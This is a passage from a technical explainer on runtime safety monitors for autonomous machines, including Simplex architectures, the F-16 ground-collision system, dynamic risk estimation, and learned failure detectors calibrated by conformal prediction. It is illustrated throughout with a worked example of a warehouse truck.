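At 2.5 m/s and 3.2 m, h is 0.37 m. With γ = 5 per second, the highest permitted acceleration a is −0.34 m/s², so the filter replaces the AI's acceleration with gentle braking. In general, the filter changes the AI's command u_AI as little as possible by choosing the command u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖² while satisfying the rule. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene sooner.

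The filter must never require more than the machine can do. At the edge of the safe set it requires braking of v/(0.3 + 2v/3), which stays below the truck's 1.5 m/s² at every speed. This assumes the truck responds to commands immediately. If commands take 0.3 s to have an effect, the filter must apply the rule to the position and speed it predicts for that later moment.

### Fallbacks that nobody has verified

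A provably safe fallback is hard to design for a machine with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not need one. At each step the main controller proposes a command, and the fallback, which may itself be a neural network, adds a sequence of commands that should lead to safety. The monitor checks the whole sequence, including the main controller's command. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and the machine carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the rest of the last sequence that passed.

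The machine starts with a safe sequence, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe one, so by induction the machine stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. This proof also holds for a monitor that rejects every proposal. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the main controller keeps full control under three conditions: each of its commands leaves a way to reach safety, the fallback controller finds that way, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

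In a simulation of the design, twelve robots on a circle with a radius of 10 units had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The monitor rejected ten proposals, every robot reached its target, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units.

The other case study used F-16 fighters, again crossing a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that imitate a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 ft of each other under the networks alone. With the monitor, the closest distance was 1,602 ft, above the required 1,500 ft. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 ft apart, while with the monitor they passed at 1,600 ft and stayed closer to their planned routes. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone led to a collision, while the minimum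 distance with the monitor was 1,500.5 ft.

The half-foot margin over the 1,500 ft limit is thin, although the limit is three times the usual threshold for a near collision. The margin also depends on the simulated aircraft behaving exactly as the monitor predicts. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for uncertainty with seven robots by using reachability analysis, which took about 2 ms on a laptop, but they consider it intractable for large nonlinear systems. Even with plain simulation, the laptop ran one F-16 at 55 times real speed, so if it simulated fifteen in turn, it could look only about 7 s ahead in the two seconds between decisions.

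### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force put runtime assurance into service on the F-16 in autumn 2014. Here the unverified controller is the human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

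In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 ft above the ground. Because the pilot was unconscious, neither the instructor's calls nor the cockpit's spoken warnings could have helped him.

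Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

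The limit on unwanted activations came from a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. They counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 s left, because an alert pilot would have acted by then. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection. One pilot in a psychological study thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

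Auto GCAS has an advantage over the warehouse truck because the terrain doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it. The truck has to continually detect where the workers are.

### If perception or the model of motion is wrong

The main objection to runtime assurance is that its proofs assume a state and a model of motion that may both be wrong. A monitor that relies on the AI's camera model will miss the same crouching worker the AI misses, even if its proof is sound. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the representation of the world that the monitor checks.

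An error in the model of motion can do as much damage. At 3 m from a standing worker, the monitor permits 2.58 m/s. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1 m/s², the truck hits the worker at about 1.5 m/s. Mehmood and colleagues reply that conventional control engineering also needs an accurate model. That is true, but it doesn't prevent the collision. A better solution is to calculate with a range of braking values, as in the reachability example, and accept a slower truck.

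For perception, engineers can give the monitor an obstacle detector of its own. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which uses a laser scanner (lidar) and a conventional geometric algorithm instead of a neural network. Its developers could prove that it detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.1 and b = 0.2 m, the detector would be certain to find a kneeling worker 0.6 m high within 4 m, but one lying on the floor, 0.3 m high, only within 1 m. To be able to stop for the second worker, the truck could never drive faster than 1.3 m/s.

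Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop for any obstacle that the AI misses and the safety layer judges critical. Because it has no lane information, it also stops for some obstacles beside the vehicle's path. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer also uses the AI's lane detection, and only releases the throttle if the obstacle is in a neighbouring lane. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator by making the AI ignore a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each design and obstacle position. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the AI alone crashed every time, and neither safety design crashed. When it was in the next lane, none of the three crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one of ten runs, compared with seven for Synergistic Simplex and all ten for the AI alone.

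The safety layer can also send the obstacle's location to the planner so that the vehicle can drive around it. Bansal and colleagues tested this in another simulator because their first driving model could not accept this input. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to use unverified AI outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is sound if the output does not feed into the protected function and the original guarantee already excludes faults in it. They count lane detection as such an output. When both lane and obstacle detection fail, however, their new design, Synergistic Simplex, is riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane fault causes an accident in 20% of cases, a missed obstacle does so in 90%, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. The risk is then 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic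 Simplex and 92% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but their formula allows a large one. A double failure is also plausible in their test vehicle, because one neural network produces both outputs from the same sensors.

The proofs also assume that sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. The second assumption suits a motorway better than an aisle where workers walk towards the truck.

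A dependability cage adds a check on the sensor data and a person who can take over. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues built one for a parcel-delivery vehicle (*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, 2023). It calculates a safe zone from the vehicle's speed and steering angle and uses lidar to check the zone for obstacles. A second monitor measures the sharpness of the camera images, which is much simpler than using a learned monitor to detect perception errors. If either check fails, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, and only a safety driver, on board or in a remote control centre, can release it. For example, the remote driver can let the vehicle continue slowly through a narrow point in the road with a smaller safe zone.

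On a test track, Aniculaesei and colleagues drove the full-size vehicle towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. They adjusted the safe zone and the detector until the vehicle stopped at least 1 m short of the obstacle throughout this range. They tested the camera check by hanging a cloth in front of the lens. These trials show that the design can work, but they did not measure how often it would fail or include moving obstacles. The lidar software also could not always separate the ground from objects on it, which matters most for low objects such as a worker's foot.

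## Estimating risk continuously during operation

A protective field or a verified monitor has to allow for a worker walking straight towards the truck, even if this rarely happens. Dynamic risk assessment estimates how likely this is in the current situation, so that the truck can adjust its speed.

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) developed much of this approach. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich et al., 2024) starts from the limits of what engineers can know during development. For example, the designers of a truck cannot know how crowded an aisle will be on a given day or how worn the brakes will be. The truck's sensors can measure many of these conditions during operation, so part of the risk assessment can be done then. *SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) argues that without this step, worst-case assumptions keep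 autonomous vehicles from reaching their full performance.

### Dynamic risk management

IESE calls the whole approach dynamic risk management and compares it to the way people operate dangerous machines. The truck monitors its surroundings and its own condition. Software assesses the risk of the current situation and of the truck's next intended action, as well as the truck's capabilities, such as how hard it can brake and how well its sensors can detect people. The software then plans how to keep the risk acceptable while losing as little performance as possible, and the truck carries out the plan.

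The two assessments belong together because the risk from a fault depends on the situation. A failed rear camera adds little risk while the truck drives forwards through an empty aisle, but a lot when it reverses out of a loading bay. A fixed rule might stop the truck in both cases.

For capabilities, IESE uses conditional safety certificates. Engineers write several guarantees in advance, attach conditions to each, and have safety experts or an independent body check the argument behind them. During operation, the software only has to work out which conditions hold. One certificate for the truck might guarantee that it stops from 2 m/s within 1.93 m when carrying light pallets, and another within 2.27 m when carrying heavy ones. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer can't know which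 tractor a farmer will use, so the baler reads the tractor's guarantees and adjusts the maximum speed to match.

These certificates use simple logic that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The risk estimate may need AI models, and Schneider and colleagues consider it an open question whether safety measures for such models can ever be as effective as those for ordinary software. They therefore keep conventional protection as a last layer of defence. Ideally, the truck slows in response to the risk estimate early enough that this layer rarely has to act.

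Some risk estimates are too slow to stop a truck in time but can still improve how a warehouse works. *A continuous risk assessment system and method for mobile robots* (Zieba and Mlynarczyk, 2025), a European patent application, describes sensors on each warehouse robot that send data to a central server. The server raises an alarm if the risk exceeds an acceptable level, and recommends measures such as speed limits or separate routes for people and robots. The design targets, which are not test results, are a processing time of at most 2 s and preferably fewer than 2% false alarms and 3% missed objects. In 2 s the example truck travels 4 m, twice its stopping distance, so its own scanner would still have to protect a worker who steps out in front of it.

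### A threshold for the truck

Suppose the truck regularly passes a corner from which workers may step into its path. In quiet hours, someone steps out at 0.2% of crossings, and at shift change at 5%. The truck fails to stop in time in 10% of these cases. The risk per crossing is then

quiet hours: 0.2% × 10% = 0.02%

shift change: 5% × 10% = 0.5%.

With a threshold of 0.1%, the truck slows only at shift change. A single fixed speed would either be needlessly slow for most of the day or expose workers to the 0.5% risk at shift change. These figures are illustrative and far too high for a real truck.

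Suppose slowing down cuts the failures from 10% to 1%. The risk at shift change falls to 0.05%, which is below the threshold. If the software used only the current risk, it would let the truck speed up again, and the risk would return to 0.5%. The software therefore has to calculate the risk of driving fast even while the truck is driving slowly.

### Physical measures and Bayesian networks

Time-to-collision is the simplest measure of how dangerous a situation is:

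time-to-collision = distance ÷ closing speed.

A truck moving at 2 m/s would reach a worker standing 6 m ahead in 6 ÷ 2 = 3 s. If she walks towards the truck at 1.6 m/s, the time falls to 6 ÷ 3.6 = 1.7 s. The calculation is quick and easy to check, but it assumes that the truck and the worker will keep moving as they are now. If she is standing beside the truck's path, it predicts no collision, even if a colleague on the other side has just called her and she may be about to cross.

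Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars, defines safe distances with parameters that engineers fix during development. Human drivers often break these rules in ordinary traffic. Schneider and colleagues warn that always obeying them may make a car too cautious without necessarily making it safer. They suggest adjusting the distances to the estimated risk and the car's current capabilities.

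Reich and Trapp's framework, SINADRA, uses a Bayesian network to anticipate what people will do. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on others. The framework includes clues about behaviour that measurements of position and speed leave out. Reich and Wellstein turned it into an open-source program with four steps: identify the type of situation, predict what another road user intends, generate the paths that road user might take, and calculate the risk. They demonstrated it in the driving simulator CARLA by estimating the risk that the car in front would brake. A pedestrian waiting at a crossing, for instance, makes braking more likely before the car's speed changes.

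A network of this kind can also deal with uncertainty about the situation itself. Suppose the truck's software can only estimate the probability p that a shift change is under way. The probability that someone steps out is

5% × p + 0.2% × (1 − p).

The risk reaches the 0.1% threshold when this probability is 1%, which happens at p = 1/6. The truck should therefore slow down well before a shift change becomes the more likely explanation for the people gathering near the corner.

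Leite, Schneider and Adler applied the method to pumps that hospital patients use to give themselves pain relief. Their network takes into account the patient's condition and the available sensors, so the estimated risk can change when staff add a heart-rate monitor. They evaluated it in a simulated clinic.

The probabilities in such a network can come from experts, data, or both. *LADRI* (2024) contrasts SINADRA with its own approach, which predicts risk with machine learning instead of a Bayesian network. The Bayesian network has the advantage that a warehouse manager can look up the 5% for shift change and dispute it.

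### Bow-tie models with live data

Many safety engineers already draw bow-tie diagrams during hazard analysis. On the left are threats, such as a worker stepping out. In the middle is the event at which control is lost, such as the truck approaching her too fast, and on the right are the consequences. Barriers along the lines may stop one event from leading to the next. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, turned this drawing into a calculation that runs during operation. For one threat with barriers B₁ to Bₙ,

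rate of harm = rate of threat × (1 − P(B₁)) × … × (1 − P(Bₙ)),

where P(B) is the probability that a barrier works in the present conditions. These conditions include known faults, the weather and the outputs of other monitors.

Suppose workers step out in front of the truck 20 times an hour at shift change. The learned planner slows in time in 99% of cases, and the scanner stops the truck in 99.9% of the rest. The estimated collision rate is 20 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0002 per hour, or one every 5,000 hours. If dust on the lens reduces the planner's success rate to 80%, the collision rate rises to 0.004 per hour, or one every 250 hours, and the truck should slow down or stop for cleaning.

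Hartsell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that steers by camera and has a separate radar-based emergency brake. They estimated each barrier's probability of success from simulations in which only one threat could occur, with 300 runs for the planner's response to slow or stopped vehicles. If a condition was present in n runs and the barrier failed in k of them, they set this probability to 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). The added constants keep the estimate below 1 even when the barrier succeeds in every run of a small sample.

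Hartsell and colleagues then drove the car through 46 scenes with varying rain and cloud, adding blurred, blocked or overexposed camera images. The 608 runs averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. They compared their changing estimates with a constant rate of 0.829, which could be known only after the runs. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes the observed results more probable, was −709.8 for the changing estimates and −740.7 for the constant rate.

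This is strong evidence that the estimates contain information about danger. But averaged over the 608 runs, the changing estimates made each result only about 5% more probable. Estimates above one collision per minute also tended to be too high. And a few of the 46 scenes had supplied data for the model, so the test may not have been fully independent.

The calculation took 0.3 ms, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each control cycle from 0.024 s to 0.217 s, which reduces the lead time.

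In a second simulation, an underwater vehicle followed a pipeline past obstacles. When one thruster's efficiency fell to 60%, the estimated probability of a collision rose to 25%. It dropped to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. A fixed distance rule cannot account for this kind of combined fault and situation. Hartsell and colleagues had not yet validated the probability estimates over many runs.

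The formula multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the barriers fail independently in the given conditions. Suppose a dust cloud that hides a worker from the truck's camera also hides her from the scanner one time in twenty. The true collision rate is then 20 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.2 per hour, fifty times the estimate of 0.004. Engineers can include the dust's effect on both barriers if they anticipate it and a monitor measures the dust.

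### Hidden states and cautious monitors

The truck can't observe directly whether a worker is about to step out. It can only infer this from camera images that may be misleading. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, define a monitor for this situation. A path π is the true sequence of states so far, and a trace τ is the sequence of observations that the monitor receives. The risk function is

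r(π) = the probability of violating the safety requirement within the next h steps, given π.

It leaves out severity, though engineers could add it. Since the monitor receives only τ, the best it can do is average the risk over all the paths that could have produced these observations:

M*(τ) = E[r(π) | τ].

This is the ideal monitor if the aim is to minimise the mean squared error. It can still be wrong about a particular worker because the observations don't settle what she will do. A monitor M is cautious if it never estimates a lower risk than the ideal monitor:

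M(τ) ≥ M*(τ) for every trace τ.

The ideal monitor requires a correct hidden Markov model, which lists the possible states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probabilities of each observation in each state. Engineers have to estimate these probabilities from limited data, so Skurka and colleagues use an interval for each transition probability. Their monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals would give. If the true model lies within the intervals, the monitor does not underestimate the risk.

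In the truck example, suppose that at shift change the camera detects a movement towards the aisle in 80% of workers who then step out and in 10% of those who stay. After such a movement, the probability that she will step out rises from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%.

If the chance of failing to stop is 10%, the risk is 3.0%. But if the data show only that between 3% and 8% of workers step out at shift change, the risk is between 2.0% and 4.1%, and a cautious monitor reports 4.1%.

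The intervals start almost as wide as possible and narrow as simulation runs accumulate. States the simulation seldom reaches keep wide intervals, so the method collects extra runs around the traces whose risk is most uncertain. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states.

Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on a simulated aircraft landing with vehicles crossing the runway, on two robots that have to avoid each other, and on a game of snakes and ladders. With the same amount of data, their monitors were more accurate than two methods that learn the risk from observations without a model of the system. Except in one version of the game, Skurka's monitors also missed fewer dangers than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, while their false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's.

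In one of the robot tests, an ordinary Markov model with single estimated probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half the traces, usually slightly. The interval version almost always overestimated it. Skurka and colleagues also built a system with dangerous states that the training data seldom reached, and the ordinary model sometimes rated a high risk there as low.

The exception among the games was a version that withheld some of the system's variables from the learner. The proof of caution does not apply there, and the interval monitor underestimated some risks. Every method's estimates were also far from the ideal for the largest models, which had over 10,000 states, and one benchmark with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. In one of the smaller tests, the interval monitor needed 20 ms for each estimate, compared with 1.8 ms for the ordinary model. That is still fast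 enough for a truck, which travels 4 cm in that time.

### Updating the safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers usually write it before the machine goes into service, and its evidence can become outdated. In 2015 Ewen Denney and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which change as operating data arrive. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) and *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describe two ways to update a safety case during operation.

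Both use subjective logic, which separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. After r successes and s failures, the belief, disbelief and uncertainty are

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

They always add up to 1. With a neutral starting assumption, the expected probability of success is b + u/2.

CUBICS calculates these values separately for each situation, such as clear daylight or rain at night. Herd and colleagues applied it to a neural network that detects objects in road images. Across all conditions, the network found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, for an expected detection rate of 65.3% with almost no uncertainty. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22 people, for an expected rate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.083. This low rate is not visible in the overall figure because there were so few foggy images.

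CUBICS can also combine the situations into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this again gave 65.3%, with an uncertainty that was 21 times that of the simple total but still below 0.2%. The combined number also doesn't show the problem in fog. The separate results are more useful because they could lead a warehouse manager to keep the truck away from a misty loading dock until someone has collected more images there.

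If the situation is unclear, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations. With an 80% chance of rain, a missed worker counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry conditions. Wrong labels can still distort the estimates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled results from clear daylight as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic because it was based on only 22 real cases.

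The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. CUBICS does not discount old evidence, so results from before a model update count as much as recent ones. It also treats every missed person alike, although missing someone right in front of the vehicle is much worse than missing someone far away.

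Herd and Heinemann focus on reacting quickly to evidence against a safety claim. Their method links a claim in the safety case to a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold. In their example, a network that detects traffic cones had found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in tests, a detection rate of 95.66%. During a simulated drive, a frame violated the indicator if the network missed at least half the cones within a set distance. The method updated the claim after every ten frames.

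If five of those frames were violations, adding them to the test results would lower the expected rate only from 95.6% to 95.4%. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that immediately converts part of the belief in the claim into disbelief. In the simulation, belief fell as soon as violations occurred and recovered slowly afterwards. The result is no longer a probability in the usual statistical sense, which they accept in order to get a prompt warning.

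The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, but a working truck has no such reference. If its camera model misses a worker, the model's output doesn't reveal the miss. Operators would need another sensor or people who check recordings to detect it, and the safety case would not reflect the failure until they did.

### Tracing risk to its source

A rising risk estimate does not tell a technician what to repair. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model that attributes the risk to the AI system's data, hardware and algorithms. They define risk as expected harm,

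R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω),

where p(ω) is the probability of an outcome ω and L(ω) is the amount of harm it causes. They then divide the total approximately into three parts:

R ≈ R_data + R_hardware + R_model.

CENTRY can't measure these parts directly, so it predicts how the AI system and its surroundings will interact, compares the prediction with what happens, and infers which hidden changes could explain the difference. It then updates its model and makes the next prediction. One set of hidden variables tracks fast-changing events, and three slower sets represent the condition of the data, hardware and algorithms. If the truck starts braking late for workers, a delay that grew over months might point to an ageing camera, while one that appeared suddenly after a software update might point to the new model.

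The response can then fit the likely cause, for example by switching to another sensor or returning to the previous model. But Banerjee and Raju caution that their division is a working allocation, not a claim about causes. Behaviour alone may not reveal the source, because a worn camera and a model trained on too few dark images can produce the same late braking. A technician should treat the attribution as a suggestion of where to look first.

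### Fewer needless stops

The best argument for estimating risk is that it lets the truck operate cautiously only when necessary. The 4.5 m protective field can stop the truck needlessly, but the 2.3 m field doesn't protect a worker who keeps walking towards the truck. Risk estimation could help protect her by slowing the truck when she seems likely to move. The benefit therefore depends on using the estimate for some of the protection that the fixed field used to provide. If the long field stays in place, the estimate can prevent stops only by slowing the truck in advance.

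Risk estimation also covers combinations of conditions that nobody would write separate rules for. A slightly dirty lens, a heavy pallet and a crowded corner may each be acceptable alone but too dangerous together. A model that includes all three can calculate the combined risk even if no engineer considered that case.

### Wrong when it matters most

The probabilities are least reliable in rare situations, which is when serious accidents tend to happen. The fog results in CUBICS are based on 22 people, compared with 4,242 in clear daylight. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated car crashed often enough to provide data, but that harm in a mature product usually comes from unusual combinations of circumstances that random simulation seldom produces. A fire drill at three in the afternoon could send fifty people past the truck's corner while the software still uses a 0.2%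 chance that anyone steps out.

Advocates reply that the truck should act on a conservative bound instead of the best estimate. Suppose the 0.2% for quiet hours comes from 2 step-outs in 1,000 crossings, and the 10% from 5 failures in 50 braking tests. The upper 95% confidence limits are about 0.63% and 20%, so the cautious risk estimate is 0.63% × 20% = 0.13%. This exceeds the threshold of 0.1%, so the truck has to drive slowly in quiet hours too. After 20 step-outs in 10,000 crossings, the step-out limit falls to 0.29% and the cautious risk estimate to 0.06%, and the truck may speed up. Requiring data before allowing a higher speed is sensible, but it means that a new truck or a seldom-used aisle gains little at first.

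These bounds account for having too few examples of a known situation. They do not help with the fire drill if the model has no category for it, because 10,000 ordinary afternoons would only make the low estimate look more certain. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate does not cover situations that nobody has encountered or imagined, so the truck still depends on the scanner in those situations.

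## Learned monitors that detect when the AI is failing

A warehouse manager tells the truck to leave a pallet "by the exit", meaning the loading bay, and the truck sets it down across the fire exit. The truck misunderstood its task, but it kept its distance from everyone and stayed within its speed limit, so neither the scanner nor the risk estimate gave any reason for an alarm. Advocates of learned monitors argue that nobody can write a rule for every mistake of this kind. They propose training a monitor to recognize failures from records of the AI at work.

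### Failures that nobody can write down

Even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make a simulated robot arm place a square nut on a peg. The model sometimes missed the nut, dropped it early or late, or left it on the peg at different wrong angles. An engineer could write a check for each of these failures, but none of the checks would detect failures in folding towels, which a real robot did in the same study.

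In longer tasks, an early mistake can also stay hidden. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, describes how a robot can misread an instruction, carry out the next steps competently, and cause damage only when it later touches something. If the truck collects the wrong pallet, it will seem to be working normally until it puts the load on a shelf too weak to hold it.

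Most of the research concerns robot arms. A robot's policy is the learned model that selects its actions. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) puts the success rate of such models at 80–90% on tasks they were trained for, but only 30–60% on new ones. Robots with such high failure rates need a way to stop or ask for help.

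### What the monitors measure

A learned monitor computes a single failure score from its observations and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. These monitors differ mainly in what they observe.

The most direct approach is to look for unfamiliar inputs. One method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first keeps its random initial values. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output on data from successful runs. For a familiar observation O the two outputs agree, and for an unfamiliar one they tend to differ, so the score is

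s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖,

where g is the fixed network and f the trained one. Xu and colleagues' own score uses a network that converts familiar observations into standard random noise. Unfamiliar observations come out as noise that is too large. Neither method needs examples of failure, which is a real advantage, because nobody wants to crash trucks to collect data. But unfamiliar does not mean dangerous. A new colour of plastic wrap around the pallets could raise the score even if the truck handles them perfectly well.

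Other monitors measure the policy's uncertainty. Some policies build an action from a sequence of symbols and calculate a probability for each symbol, so low probabilities suggest that the policy is uncertain. Other policies draw each action at random from a learned distribution, so the monitor can draw several and measure how much they differ. Simple variance is misleading here because it is high when half the sampled paths pass a pallet on the left and half on the right, even if every path is fine. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses entropy, which stays low when the samples form a few tight groups and rises when they scatter.

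A related sign of failure is inconsistency between successive plans. Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If one plan has the truck turning left in one second and the next has it turning right at that same moment, something may be wrong. The best-known method for detecting this, STAC, samples many plans at each step and measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts.

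Gu and colleagues look inside the policy, at its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. In one simulated benchmark, the activations of a failing robot moved into the same region whatever the task, which they call the "failure zone". In one run, they entered it when the robot dropped a pot. The monitor, also called SAFE, is a small network that learns from both successful and failed runs. One version calculates

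s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where e_t is the activations at step t, g is the small network, and σ converts its output to a value between 0 and 1. The score can only rise during a run, so many slightly suspicious steps can trigger an alarm as surely as a few very suspicious ones. For training, someone has to label each run as a success or a failure, but not mark when it went wrong.

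The last type of monitor is a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. An engineer could have it answer "Is the pallet in the loading bay?" after each delivery. It is best suited to the blocked fire exit because it can compare the scene with the meaning of the instruction.

### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

A failure score of 0.7 means little until someone knows what successful runs score. Conformal prediction is a method for setting the threshold from such runs. With n = 100 successful runs and a false-alarm target of α = 5%, the simplest version works as follows:

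1. Collect 100 successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score that each run reached.
3. Sort these 100 values from lowest to highest and calculate k = (n + 1) × (1 − α) = 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, rounded up to 96.
4. Use the 96th value as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever the score in a new run exceeds it.

If a new successful run is exchangeable with the 100 earlier ones, meaning that the 101 runs are equally probable in any order, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places lie above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5/101, or about 4.95%, whatever the score measures.

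A single threshold for the whole run is crude, because scores rise and fall as a task proceeds. The studies by Xu, Gu and Römer all use a threshold that changes with time. The engineer splits the successful runs into two groups and averages the scores in the first group to get a typical curve μ_t, then finds the largest amount by which each run in the second group ever exceeds this curve. The threshold is μ_t + h, where h is a high quantile of these excesses. If the second group contains 100 runs, h is again the 96th smallest value. More refined versions also let the margin vary with time.

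Replacing a constant threshold with a time-varying one can make alarms come much earlier. In Xu and colleagues' nut task, a successful run took 151 steps on average. STAC raised its alarms at step 352 on average with a constant threshold, and at step 119 with a time-varying one. Alarms also came earlier in the other seven simulated settings, but accuracy got worse in three of them.

### What the threshold guarantees

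The guarantee limits the rate of false alarms per run, so if the truck makes 200 trips in a shift, a rate of 5% still allows ten false alarms. A stricter target requires more data, with at least 999 successful runs needed for 0.1%. The 4.95% is also an average over all the sets of 100 runs the engineer might have collected, so with one unlucky set, the true rate could be 8%.

The guarantee does not cover misses. A monitor that produced random scores would meet the 5% target but detect only about 5% of failures. An engineer could limit misses by calibrating on failed runs instead, but would then need a collection of failures that resemble future ones.

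The guarantee also does not hold under distribution shift. When Gu and colleagues set their thresholds on familiar tasks and then tried new ones, the false-alarm rate exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues calibrated a monitor on a real robot's normal work, then crumpled the towel it was handling or changed the towel's colour. In some of these trials, the monitor flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successful runs were slow and jerky and might deserve to count as failures.

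The researchers also tried recalibrating under the changed conditions, where they had only 13 or 14 successful runs for setting the margin's width. With so few runs, even setting the threshold at their highest value can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 7%. An operator who moves the truck to a new warehouse has the same problem, and must either collect successful runs there or work without the guarantee.

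### Tests on real robots

Gu and colleagues ran the largest of these robot trials, using a Franka arm, a common research robot. They chose 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, stacking blocks and unfolding a cloth, and collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, 780 in all. They trained the monitor on ten tasks, held out the other three as new tasks, and repeated the experiment with five different splits.

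Detection and false-alarm rates depend on the threshold, so the results were summarised as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50% for a monitor that guesses.

| Monitor on the real arm | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summed version | 86.8% | 64.2% |
| Distance to stored activations | 80.4% | 60.3% |
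| Best score from symbol probabilities | 59.2% | 53.5% |
| Consistency of successive plans, one sample | 45.2% | 38.0% |

SAFE works fairly well on familiar tasks, but it puts more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order on new ones. The drop was much smaller on the simulated benchmarks, from 81.4% to 78.0% on average. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures on the real arm were more varied and so did not share a common pattern in the activations. The consistency check did worse than guessing, although it had been among the better methods on some of the simulated tasks.

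These percentages use the highest score in the whole run, so they don't show whether the alarm came early. To test the timing, people watched videos of failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in. SAFE often raised its alarm before that moment, and in one simulated benchmark it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. An alarm that early probably reflects a difficult task or starting position, since the robot had hardly moved.

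Timing can also distort such tests. The simulator ended a run when the robot succeeded, so failed runs always lasted longer than successful ones, and a monitor that only counted seconds could have scored perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one.

Xu and colleagues tested their monitors on two Franka arms that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, with 20 to 50 test runs in each setting. They trained the monitors only on successful runs. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that the monitor detected and the share of successes that it did not flag. With the best of several scores chosen in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 74%, compared with 76% in simulation.

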